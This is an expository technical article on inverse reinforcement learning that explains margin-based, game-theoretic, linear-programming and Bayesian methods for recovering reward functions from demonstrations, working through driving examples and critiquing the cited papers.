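# Choosing reward function designs in inverse reinforcement learning

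## Recovering a reward from behaviour, and the three design choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a record of how someone behaves, what reward they were acting to obtain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. This suits chess, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but it suits driving much less well. Abbeel and Ng (2004) observed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a highway driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could state how much weight each factor should get. They wrote that engineers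 often adjust a reward by hand until it produces the behaviour they want.

Economists have long studied nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, mostly to predict how people would respond to a new policy such as a tax. Researchers also try to recover preferences from records of physicians' treatment decisions and shoppers' use of coupons (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

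### The decision process behind a demonstration

Most work in the field models the demonstrator with a Markov decision process. Its states describe the situation at one moment, such as a car's lane, speed and gap to the car ahead. Its actions are what the demonstrator can do, such as brake, accelerate or change lane. The dynamics, also called the transition function, give the probability of each next state after each action. For example, braking on a wet road may cut the speed by a lot or a little. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, such as −1 for touching another car. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a collision ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as one now.

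A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for every action. For example, "Brake if the gap is under two seconds, otherwise hold speed" is a policy. The return of a drive is its discounted total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . The value of a policy is its average return, given the dynamics and where drives begin. An optimal policy has the highest possible value.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from the person or agent whose reward the learner is trying to infer. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car that must merge into a congested freeway. The NGSIM dataset contains trajectories of real cars doing this. Such a record shows what drivers did only in the situations that arose, usually a small part of all possible situations, and it never includes the rewards.

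A feature is a measured property of a state or action. Abbeel and Ng suggest, for driving, whether the car has just collided and whether it is in the middle lane. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each φ is a feature and each w its weight. Learning the reward then means finding the weights. The value of a policy becomes the same weighted sum applied to its feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. "Linear" is easy to misread here. As Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the features may themselves be nonlinear functions of the state, so a linear reward can express anything a nonlinear one can, provided that someone has supplied the right features. That proviso carries a great deal of weight.

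### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Stuart Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 1998, without proposing an algorithm. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a version of it. The learner starts with measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. It must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. This relies on two large assumptions, that the agent optimises something and that the learner has a model of the environment. Later researchers have relaxed both.

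Andrew Ng and Russell, who published the first algorithms in 2000, noticed a more basic difficulty. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's, whether they drove carefully or recklessly.

Excluding the zero reward removes only one of the unwanted solutions. Doubling all rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as does potential shaping, which adds terms that cancel along every path. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which fixes the scale and rules out the zero reward, but note that infinitely many rewards can still share one optimal policy. Researchers call the problem ill-posed because of this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust still describe it that way in 2026, and they treat the algorithms as different principles for choosing one reward from those that fit the behaviour.

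For example, a driver chooses between a fast route, with delay 0, and a slow route, with delay 1, and takes the fast one 8 times in 10. Delay is the only feature and the reward is −w × delay, so w measures how much the driver dislikes delay. The dynamics are trivial, since the choice of route fixes the delay, and there is no future to discount. An exactly optimal driver would always take the fast route if w were positive and always take the slow route if w were negative. Only w = 0 allows a mixture, so assuming exact optimality leads back to the zero reward.

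To infer anything more useful from "8 in 10", the analyst needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how the demonstrator's reward produces actions. The rule must allow for choices that are not the best. A common one is the softmax rule, which makes better actions more probable but not certain.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy directly to reproduce the demonstrated action in each state, without inferring a reward. The usual reason for inferring one is transfer. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that a copied policy depends on the dynamics under which the demonstrator acted, whereas a learner with a reward can compute a new policy when the dynamics change.

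The experiments they cite, by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, support this with a qualification. Inverse reinforcement learning outperformed direct imitation when the reward was simple or the experimenters had perturbed the dynamics, but it did worse when the reward was complicated and the dynamics were unchanged. The same researchers later found that it could also outperform imitation with complicated rewards if it had good representations of the reward and the transition function.

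Adams and colleagues go further and call the learned reward independent of the environment's dynamics, which seems too strong. The demonstrator's own reward may be independent of them, but a learned reward is one of many that fit the behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that two rewards which produce identical behaviour under the original dynamics can produce different behaviour under new ones. How the reward is chosen from those that fit therefore matters most when the dynamics change, which is when a learned reward is supposed to be useful.

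### Three questions for the designer

Osa and colleagues list two design questions as specific to inverse reinforcement learning: which objective should single out one reward, and whether the reward should be linear or nonlinear in the features. They also classify inverse reinforcement learning methods by whether the method has access to the dynamics, a question they raise for imitation learning in general.

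The objective is the criterion for choosing one reward among the many that fit the demonstrated behaviour. Most of the surveyed methods belong to two families. Maximum margin objectives, which were popular in early work, favour a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. With maximum entropy objectives, the most random distribution over behaviour is chosen from those that match the demonstrator's features on average, on the principle that it assumes the least beyond the data. Maximum entropy had become the dominant choice by 2018.

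A model-based method represents the dynamics with transition probabilities that it knows or has learned. It can calculate how a candidate policy would perform without running it, so it tends to need less data. However, the model can be hard to obtain, and Osa and colleagues give contact between deformable objects as an example. A model-free method runs the candidate policy, in a simulator or on the machine itself, and works from the resulting trajectories. It can handle unknown and nonlinear dynamics but needs a great many trajectories.

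On the form of the reward, they observe that complex robot tasks require nonlinear rewards, which are harder to learn. They advise choosing the simplest form that is expressive enough. This is sound advice, but it does not help a designer who cannot tell in advance which forms are expressive enough.

The survey sorts existing methods into a grid by dynamics and form of reward. The number of papers in each cell was as follows.

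| | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | 2 | 9 |
| Nonlinear reward | 2 | 5 |

One paper, by Silver and colleagues, appears in both model-based cells. The two entries for model-free methods with nonlinear rewards are guided cost learning, by Finn and colleagues, and generative adversarial imitation learning, by Ho and Ermon, both from 2016. Osa and colleagues remarked that researchers had not investigated this combination well. Model-free methods with linear rewards were just as scarce, so the gap was in model-free work as a whole. The survey also classifies the two 2016 methods inconsistently, since another of its tables lists Finn's as model-based and Ho and Ermon's under behavioural cloning.

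The counts date from 2018 and no longer describe the field. Rawat and Rust now list adversarial methods, and model-free estimators built on deep neural networks, among the field's main ways of handling large problems. Kang's lecture note includes adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) and IQ-Learn (2021), which are both missing from the grid. The three questions are still a reasonable way to tell methods apart.

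### The loop that most methods share

However a designer answers these questions, the resulting algorithm usually has the same outline. Osa and colleagues give a version of it, Arora and Doshi give another, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as two coupled steps, one for the reward and one for the policy. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Start from a guess at the reward, for example arbitrary weights on the features.
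2. Find a good policy for that reward, by planning or by reinforcement learning.
3. Compare how often this policy visits each state and takes each action with how often the demonstrator did.
4. Change the reward so that the demonstrations look better relative to the policy, and return to step 2 until the difference is small enough.

Suppose the current guess puts too little weight on the gap behind a merging car. The policy from step 2 then cuts in closer than the recorded drivers did, step 3 detects the discrepancy, and step 4 raises the weight. The objective determines what counts as a discrepancy and how the reward should change in response. Access to the dynamics determines whether steps 2 and 3 use calculation or sampling. The form of the reward determines what step 4 adjusts, which may be a handful of weights or all the parameters of a neural network.

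Step 2 is the inner loop, and according to Arora and Doshi it dominates the running time. Rawat and Rust write that one sweep of the basic planning algorithm takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. If the merging car has five actions and is described by four variables with 20 levels each, there are 160,000 states and a sweep takes roughly 128 billion operations, or far fewer if each state can lead to only a few others. Planning needs many sweeps, and the whole computation starts again each time the reward changes. A fifth variable with 20 levels would multiply the 128 billion operations by 400.

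### Measuring efficiency and reliability

A method can need little of one resource and a lot of another. Demonstrations take the time of whoever gives them. Environment samples, the trajectories that the learner generates for itself, take simulator time or cause wear on a robot. Computation is a separate requirement, and a model-based method may need few demonstrations and no environment samples but take days to plan. "Sample efficiency" sometimes refers to demonstrations and sometimes to environment samples, so it is worth checking which a paper means.

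Reliability covers how well the learned reward performs in the demonstration environment, how well it performs after transfer to a different one, and how close it is to the true reward. A reward can perform well without being close to the true one. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, but noted that it does not necessarily recover the demonstrator's reward.

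It is hard to measure how close a learned reward is to the true one. Arora and Doshi point out that a reward and a rescaled copy of it may be far apart numerically and still lead to the same behaviour, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere may lead to very different behaviour. Comparing policies state by state can also mislead, since a different action in one state could mean crashing instead of merging. They conclude that the comparison should use the policies' values.

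The usual measure of this kind is the expected value difference. Let R* be the true reward, π* an optimal policy for R*, and π̂ an optimal policy for the learned reward. Then

EVD = V(π*, R*) − V(π̂, R*),

where V(π, R*) is the value of policy π under the true reward. It is the return lost by acting optimally for the learned reward, and zero is a perfect score. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts it because it allows a comparison between methods whose learned rewards have quite different functional forms.

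Experimenters can calculate the expected value difference only when they know the true reward, which in practice mostly means in simulated tasks. Brown and Niekum also note that multiplying the true weights by any positive number multiplies the expected value difference by the same number, so figures from two papers are not comparable unless the true weights were scaled the same way in both.

In the two-route example, let the true w be 1. With any positive learned weight, whether 0.01 or 100, the car takes the fast route and the expected value difference is 0. With a negative weight, it takes the slow route and loses 1. With a weight of 0, the routes tie, and the loss is anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the planner breaks ties. Copying the driver, who takes the fast route 8 times in 10, would lose 0.2. The size of w matters only when the car has to weigh delay against something else,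 such as a toll.

Transfer is a harder test, even in this example. Suppose the fast route is a motorway, and a second learner, using a different feature, has learned a reward of 1 for being on the motorway and 0 otherwise. This reward also gives an expected value difference of 0 in the original environment. If roadworks then swap the delays on the two roads, the reward based on delay moves the car to the other road and the difference stays at 0, while the motorway reward keeps the car in the queue and the difference rises to 1. No number of demonstrations from before the roadworks could have distinguished the two rewards, because the motorway was always the road without the delay.

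## Largest-margin objectives with linear rewards and known dynamics, 2000 to 2008

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

The first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms rested on an exact test of whether a reward could explain a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived it for an optimal demonstrator, assuming that the analyst has the complete dynamics and the whole policy. Let the reward depend only on the state, and let a₁ stand for whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state. R is the list of rewards, one per state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator acts, and Pₐ is the same table for some other action a. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator goes next, so

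V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix.

A policy is optimal if no single departure from it pays. Taking action a once and then returning to the policy must earn no more than following the policy throughout. Both options collect the same reward in the current state, so, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that reward cancels and only the value of the next state matters: P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives

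(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The rewards are the only unknowns here, and they enter linearly, with one inequality for each state and each action not taken.

For example, suppose a road has a clear lane and a blocked lane, and a car can pick either one at every step. If the demonstrator always picks the clear lane, the condition reduces to R(clear) ≥ R(blocked). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, as do −3 and −100, or 5 and 5.

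### Choosing one reward by linear programming

To pick one reward from all those that pass, Ng and Russell added an objective. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as follows: maximise

Σ (gap between a₁ and the next best action in state s) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

with both sums over all states, subject to the optimality condition and to a cap, |R(s)| ≤ Rmax. The first term favours rewards under which the demonstrator's choices are clearly better than the alternatives. The second favours small rewards, and tends to leave most states with a reward of exactly zero. The cap is necessary because doubling every reward would double every gap. All of this is linear or can be made so, which means that standard linear programming software can solve it.

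Ng and Russell called these criteria "natural heuristics", and the two-lane road shows why "heuristics" is the right word. The gap is R(clear) − R(blocked) in both states, so the program maximises 2(R(clear) − R(blocked)) − λ(|R(clear)| + |R(blocked)|). If λ is below 2, the solution is +Rmax for the clear lane and −Rmax for the blocked one, but if λ is above 2, it is zero for both, which is the useless reward that the objective was supposed to exclude. The driver's behaviour is the same in both cases, so everything beyond the ordering of the lanes comes from the analyst's choice of λ and Rmax.

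Optimal behaviour does not imply that the demonstrator's true reward has a large gap between the best choice and the alternatives, or that it is zero almost everywhere. A commuter may correctly choose the better of two almost equally good roads, and the program will then exaggerate the small gap between them. Rewards that are zero almost everywhere suit a maze with one exit, but not a driver who cares about fuel, because driving on any stretch of road uses fuel.

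For some policies, only constant rewards satisfy the optimality condition. Komanduru and Honorio describe a case in which no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal, but this is slightly too strong, since a constant reward always does. If the driver on the two-lane road changes lane at every step, the condition requires each lane to be at least as good as the other, so the two rewards must be equal. The analyst would need a reward for changing lane, which a reward on states alone cannot express.

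Errors in the estimated dynamics, P₁ or Pₐ, can also reverse a borderline inequality. Komanduru and Honorio proved that, given enough samples, their own version of the program still returns a reward that makes the policy optimal under the true dynamics. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states and with 1/β², where β measures how clearly the best-separating reward favours the demonstrator's actions, so it grows without limit as β approaches zero.

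Recent work often keeps the inequalities and postpones choosing a single reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume an upper limit on how far each of several imperfect demonstrators falls short of optimal, and keep only the rewards consistent with all the limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but not enlarge it. The set still contains a constant reward, which a linear programming solver may return, so this approach also needs a further criterion for choosing a reward.

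Ng and Russell also considered the more realistic case in which the analyst has only recorded trajectories. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes their procedure, in which the reward is linear in a set of features and the algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies, starting with a random one. The algorithm chooses the weights under which the demonstrator outscores the listed policies by the largest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. Abbeel and Ng used nearly the same loop in 2004, but their aim was to produce a good policy, whether or not the reward was right.

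### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume a linear reward, w·φ(s), with known features between 0 and 1 and unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Because the reward is linear, the value of a policy π is w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's vector of feature expectations. The dynamics and the policy therefore affect the value only through μ(π).

Let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose own feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. Then

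|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since a weighted sum of differences cannot exceed the length of the weight vector times the length of the difference vector. The second holds because the weight vector has length at most 1. The learner does not need to find w. If two drivers spend the same discounted time in each lane and collide equally often, and these are the only features, they score the same whether the true reward penalises collisions or encourages them. The demonstrator does not need to be optimal either.

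The remaining problem is to find such a policy, and the max-margin algorithm does it in this way:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t ≤ ε.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, record its feature expectations and return to step 2.

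Step 2 is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. The demonstrator is one group and the learner's policies are the other. The limit on the length of w makes the problem a quadratic program instead of a linear one.

When the loop stops, there are no weights of length at most 1 under which the demonstrator outperforms every listed policy by more than ε. At least one listed policy is therefore nearly as good as the demonstrator under the true weights, but the algorithm cannot identify which one. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person could inspect the policies and choose. Otherwise, a second quadratic program finds the mixture of policies whose average feature expectations are closest to μ_E. The learner runs the mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start and following it to the end.

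The projection algorithm avoids solving a quadratic program at each iteration. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses the difference μ_E − μ̄ as the reward weights. These weights reward features that are too low in the mixture compared with the expert and penalise those that are too high. The learner computes an optimal policy for these weights, then moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations. In the gridworld tests, this algorithm converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

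Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, later recognised it as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general technique from 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Using a known refinement of that method, they added steps that reduce the weight of policies from earlier iterations that now make the mixture worse. With these steps, the number of iterations grows with log(1/ε) rather than 1/ε², if the number of features and the discount factor are fixed.

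### How many iterations and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem limits the number of iterations for both of their algorithms. With k features, they stop after at most

O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations. The proof shows that each iteration shrinks the distance to μ_E by at least a fixed factor. For 10 features and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, that factor is about 0.9995, which gives a limit of about 6,900 iterations, each with a full planning problem inside it. In their driving experiments, Abbeel and Ng ran 30.

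The second theorem concerns demonstrations. The learner has to estimate μ_E by averaging over m recorded trajectories. To perform within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The proof applies a standard bound on the error of an average to each feature separately, then adds up the probabilities of failure. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no return can exceed 1/(1−γ), and setting ε(1−γ) = 0.1 limits the loss to a tenth of that maximum. With 10 features and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives 2,000 × ln 400, or about 12,000 trajectories. Halving the permitted loss would raise this to about 48,000. The formula does not depend on the number of states, which Arora and Doshi count as an advantage of the approach.

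In practice the algorithm needed far fewer trajectories than the bound. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region and a discount factor of 0.99. Attempted moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. For 64 features, the same tolerances give a bound of about 100,000 trajectories, but the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance with what they describe as "only a few". Copying the demonstrator's action in each visited state took far more trajectories.

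The discrepancy arises partly because the bound has to cover the worst case, in which every feature varies as widely as it can and all the errors matter. In the grid, only about one region in ten carried any reward on average, so errors in the other features did no harm. The experimenters also made the test easier by scoring the best policy in the set that the algorithm returned. Someone without the true reward could not have identified that policy as reliably.

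In the driving test, one of the researchers demonstrated each of five styles for two minutes in a simulator, and the learner had 15 features for lane position and distance to the nearest car. Judging by the videos, the learner reproduced all five styles. The "nice" demonstrator spent about 60% of the discounted time in the right lane and never collided, and the learned policy spent 60% there and almost never collided. For the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the learned weight on collisions was positive. The weights look sensible, although they have no theoretical guarantee.

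All of this depends on having the right features. If the true reward differs from every weighted sum of the features by up to e in some state, Abbeel and Ng state that the extra loss is at most of order e, which omits a constant factor that depends on γ. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) includes this factor for a related algorithm and bounds the extra loss by 2e/(1−γ). The 1/(1−γ) arises because the error can recur at every step, and the 2 because the weighted sum can overstate the learner's return and understate the demonstrator's. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can reduce the return by 2 units out of a possible 100, and an error of 0.1 can reduce it by 20. More demonstrations do not reduce this loss.

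### Maximum margin planning

Feature matching, as described so far, uses one environment, but mobile robots face a new map on every trip. Their designers usually have a good planner but no reliable way to turn sensor readings into costs. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) learns one set of weights from many example paths, each on its own map with its own start, goal and dynamics. It chooses weights to make the planner reproduce the teacher's paths, without assuming that the teacher is maximising a reward.

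Let f(path) be the total of each feature along a path. For every example and every alternative path on the same map, the method requires

w·f(example) + slack ≥ w·f(alternative) + loss(alternative),

and it minimises ½‖w‖² plus a price for slack. The simplest loss is the number of cells that the alternative visits and the teacher did not. An alternative that strays into 2 new cells must score at least 2 points worse than the example, and one that strays into 40 must score at least 40 points worse. Without this scaling, a near miss would need to lose by as much as a disastrous route.

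Slack lets each example violate its inequality in exchange for a penalty in the objective. Teachers are inconsistent and features are incomplete, so there may be no weights that satisfy every inequality. With slack, a solution always exists, and the size of the penalty determines how closely the method fits difficult examples. This is a considerable practical advantage over Ng and Russell's first program, which requires the demonstrator's policy to be exactly optimal.

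There are far too many alternative paths to list, but only the best one matters for each example. The algorithm finds it by adding the loss to the map, which temporarily raises the reward of cells away from the teacher's path, and then running the ordinary planner. It then moves the weights towards the features of the teacher's path and away from those of the planner's path, and repeats. Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a standard fast search algorithm, as the planner. The algorithm still has an inner loop, but each pass takes much less computation than solving a general decision process.

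In one test, a single example path on a satellite image taught the planner to follow roads on a different part of the map. Another example, which kept to the trees, taught it to prefer concealed routes. A classifier trained on laser data from a helicopter to choose the next cell directly typically picked the right cell 70 to 85% of the time, but its complete paths were poor. Even at 85%, assuming independent errors, the chance of 20 correct moves in a row is only about 4%. The published comparisons are mostly pictures of typical paths, so they support the method but don't measure its advantage very precisely.

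The basic method keeps the reward linear in the features. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues soon extended it with boosting in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2006).

### Doing better than the demonstrator

A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations also matches the demonstrator's faults. Syed and Schapire objected to this and added one piece of prior knowledge, namely whether each feature is good or bad. After flipping the bad ones, all the weights are non-negative, and they can be scaled to sum to 1. The learner then looks for the policy that maximises its advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights:

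v* = max over policies π of min over weights w of w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

This is a zero-sum game between the learner and an imaginary opponent who chooses the weights. The learner can always do at least as well as the demonstrator, so v* is never negative. It is positive when some policy, or mixture of policies, beats the demonstrator on every feature.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm solves the game by starting with equal feature weights and computing an optimal policy for them. It then shrinks each feature's weight by a factor that depends on how well the policy did on that feature compared with the demonstrator, so the features on which it did worse gain relative weight. After many rounds, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies. The number of rounds grows with ln k, whereas the projection algorithm's bound grows with k ln k. They proved that the mixture scores at least the demonstrator's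 value plus v*, minus a small error.

They compared the projection algorithm with the game-based one on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions a second. The projection algorithm reproduced both the speed and the collisions, while the game-based policy drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. When a second demonstrator drove slowly, hit cars on purpose and left the road, the game-based policy drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

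However, when the algorithm received no demonstrations, its policy also drove at medium speed with no collisions or excursions. The improvement over the bad demonstrator therefore apparently came from the signs of the features, not the demonstrations. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when its sign is uncertain. If the designer does this for every feature, v* falls to zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

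They also sketched a version for unknown dynamics, which estimates the transition probabilities from the demonstrations and treats rarely visited states as dead ends. The number of trajectories it needs grows with the cube of the number of states, so it loses the small dependence on state space size that made the original guarantee attractive.

*Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* later presented a similar method for training on examples of correct answers, as in supervised fine-tuning. The number of demonstrations the method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards.

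Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, removed the inner loop altogether. Their unknowns are the numbers x(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that the learner takes action a in state s. A set of such numbers corresponds to a real policy if none is negative and the visits balance:

Σₐ x(s,a) = (probability of starting in s) + γ Σ x(s′,a) P(s | s′,a),

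where the sum on the right is over all previous states s′ and actions a. In words, every visit to a state is either a start or an arrival from somewhere else. Feature expectations are linear in x, so one linear program can maximise the smallest advantage over the demonstrator on any feature. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/Σₐ x(s,a). This is a single policy that chooses afresh at each step, which is easier to describe and inspect than a lottery over many policies. The same formula also converts the mixtures from the earlier algorithms into single policies with the same value.

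In grid tests with optimal demonstrators, the linear program was faster than the game-based algorithm. On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions, it took 80 seconds to reach 95% of the demonstrator's value, against 308 seconds for the fastest version of the game-based algorithm. On a 48 by 48 grid with a separate feature for each of its 2,304 cells, the times were 11 and 1,128 seconds. Syed and colleagues also ran a driving test in which each demonstrator cared about only one feature, and they scored the policies under randomly chosen weights. The fast driver averaged 8.25, the linear program that learned from it 8.84, and the game-based algorithm 9.83. The order was the same for the other two drivers. The two methods have identical guarantees, but when several policies beat the demonstrator, the linear program can return any that maximises the smallest advantage, even if another is much better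 on the remaining features.

### The margin in the two-route example

In the two-route example, where the reward is −w × delay, only w = 0 makes the driver's 80/20 mix optimal. The driver's average delay is 0.2, so if w is positive, always taking the fast route beats the driver by 0.2w. If w is negative, always taking the slow route beats the driver by 0.8|w|. The driver's largest possible margin over both of these policies is therefore zero.

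Maximum margin planning gives a usable answer because it allows slack in its margin constraints. Suppose each day's trip is one example, choosing the other route counts as a loss of 1, and the penalty on w is very small. If the penalty on slack equals the slack, the average penalty is 0.8(1 − w) + 0.2(1 + w) for w between −1 and 1, and the best weight is w = 1. If the penalty is the slack squared, the best weight is about 0.6. The car always takes the fast route in both cases, but the inferred strength of the driver's dislike of delay depends on how the designer penalizes slack.

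If the designer also specifies that delay is bad, the game-based method chooses the fast route every time and gains v* = 0.2 over the driver. It would make the same choice if the driver had taken the fast route 3 times in 10.

The projection algorithm imitates the driver exactly from either starting route. If it starts with the policy of always taking the slow route, its first reward is −0.8 × delay, and the fast route is optimal for that reward. The point nearest the driver on the line between the two policies is the 80/20 mixture. If it starts with the fast route, which has less delay than the driver's average, its first reward is +0.2 × delay. The slow route is optimal for that reward, and the projection again gives the 80/20 mixture. Both runs match the driver's average delay, and therefore the driver's value under any w, so the algorithm can guarantee imitation without recovering the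 reward. But the two rewards have opposite signs, and a planner that kept the second one would take the slow route every day.

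## Bayesian and maximum entropy objectives, from 2007

Margin methods are poorly suited to a driver who takes the fast route 8 times in 10, because they include no assumption about how often someone who dislikes delay will still take the slow one. From 2007, researchers began to express this assumption as a probability for each choice. Each candidate reward then implies a probability for the recorded behaviour, and the designer can use these probabilities to compare rewards.

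### A probability distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their example, a policy keeps returning the agent to one state, from which it randomly either stays there or moves to one of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain this policy. They therefore inferred a probability distribution over reward functions.

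The method needs a prior, which describes how plausible each reward is before the demonstrations, and a likelihood, which describes how probable the demonstrations are under each reward. Their likelihood is a softmax rule:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s,b)),

where Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The number α expresses confidence in the demonstrator. With α = 0, the demonstrator chooses at random, and with a large α, the demonstrator almost always picks the best action. If the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout, the probabilities of the separate choices multiply. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the updated distribution over rewards, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

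In the two-route example, with α = 1, the driver takes the fast route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If the prior is flat and the driver takes the fast route on 8 trips out of 10, the posterior for w has a mean of about 1.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.9, and there is a 2% chance that w is negative. After 80 trips out of 100, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation 0.25. The most probable weight is 1.39 in both cases, so reporting only that value would hide the difference in uncertainty. The choice probabilities depend only on the product αw, so assuming α = 2 would halve the means, the standard deviations and the most probable weight.

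Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator of the likelihood as a constant in their formula for the posterior, although it changes with the reward. Without the denominator, the likelihood of 8 fast trips and 2 slow ones is proportional to e^(−2w), which is greatest when w is as negative as the prior allows. This would imply that the driver enjoys delay, so an implementation of the method needs to keep the denominator.

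A designer can use the prior to encode knowledge of the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states should have almost no reward. If a few goal states should have high rewards and the rest low ones, they suggest a beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. For simulated adventure games, they used an Ising prior, under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, whether a door is locked should make little difference to the reward. The Ising prior gave a smaller error in the learned reward than uniform or Gaussian priors.

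Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the demonstrator is optimal and the analyst knows the whole policy. The penalty λ, which strongly affected the results in the two-lane road example, therefore amounts to a belief that rewards are close to zero.

### Sampling the posterior and acting on it

The posterior has no convenient formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which takes a random walk over a grid of possible rewards:

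1. Start from a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the new reward. If not, update it with a few steps of planning.
4. Move to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

The rewards visited on a long enough walk are a sample from the posterior. Neighbouring rewards usually have nearly the same optimal policy, so each pass through the inner loop takes much less computation than planning from scratch.

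With a uniform prior and N states, the walk needs on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps if the largest permitted reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Ramachandran and Amir regard this condition as harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But with α fixed and rewards that small, the demonstrations in their proof can change the log posterior only by a bounded amount, however large N is. The theorem therefore covers cases where the demonstrations carry fairly little information, and sampling may take much longer when they carry more.

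For a fixed policy, the value is a weighted sum of the rewards. The average value over the posterior therefore equals the value under the average reward, so a learner who wants the highest average return can plan once, using the posterior mean. Planning with the most probable reward may not give the highest average return, and if the posterior has several separate peaks, that reward represents only one of them. The rest of the posterior helps a designer judge how far to trust the answer, or whether to collect more demonstrations.

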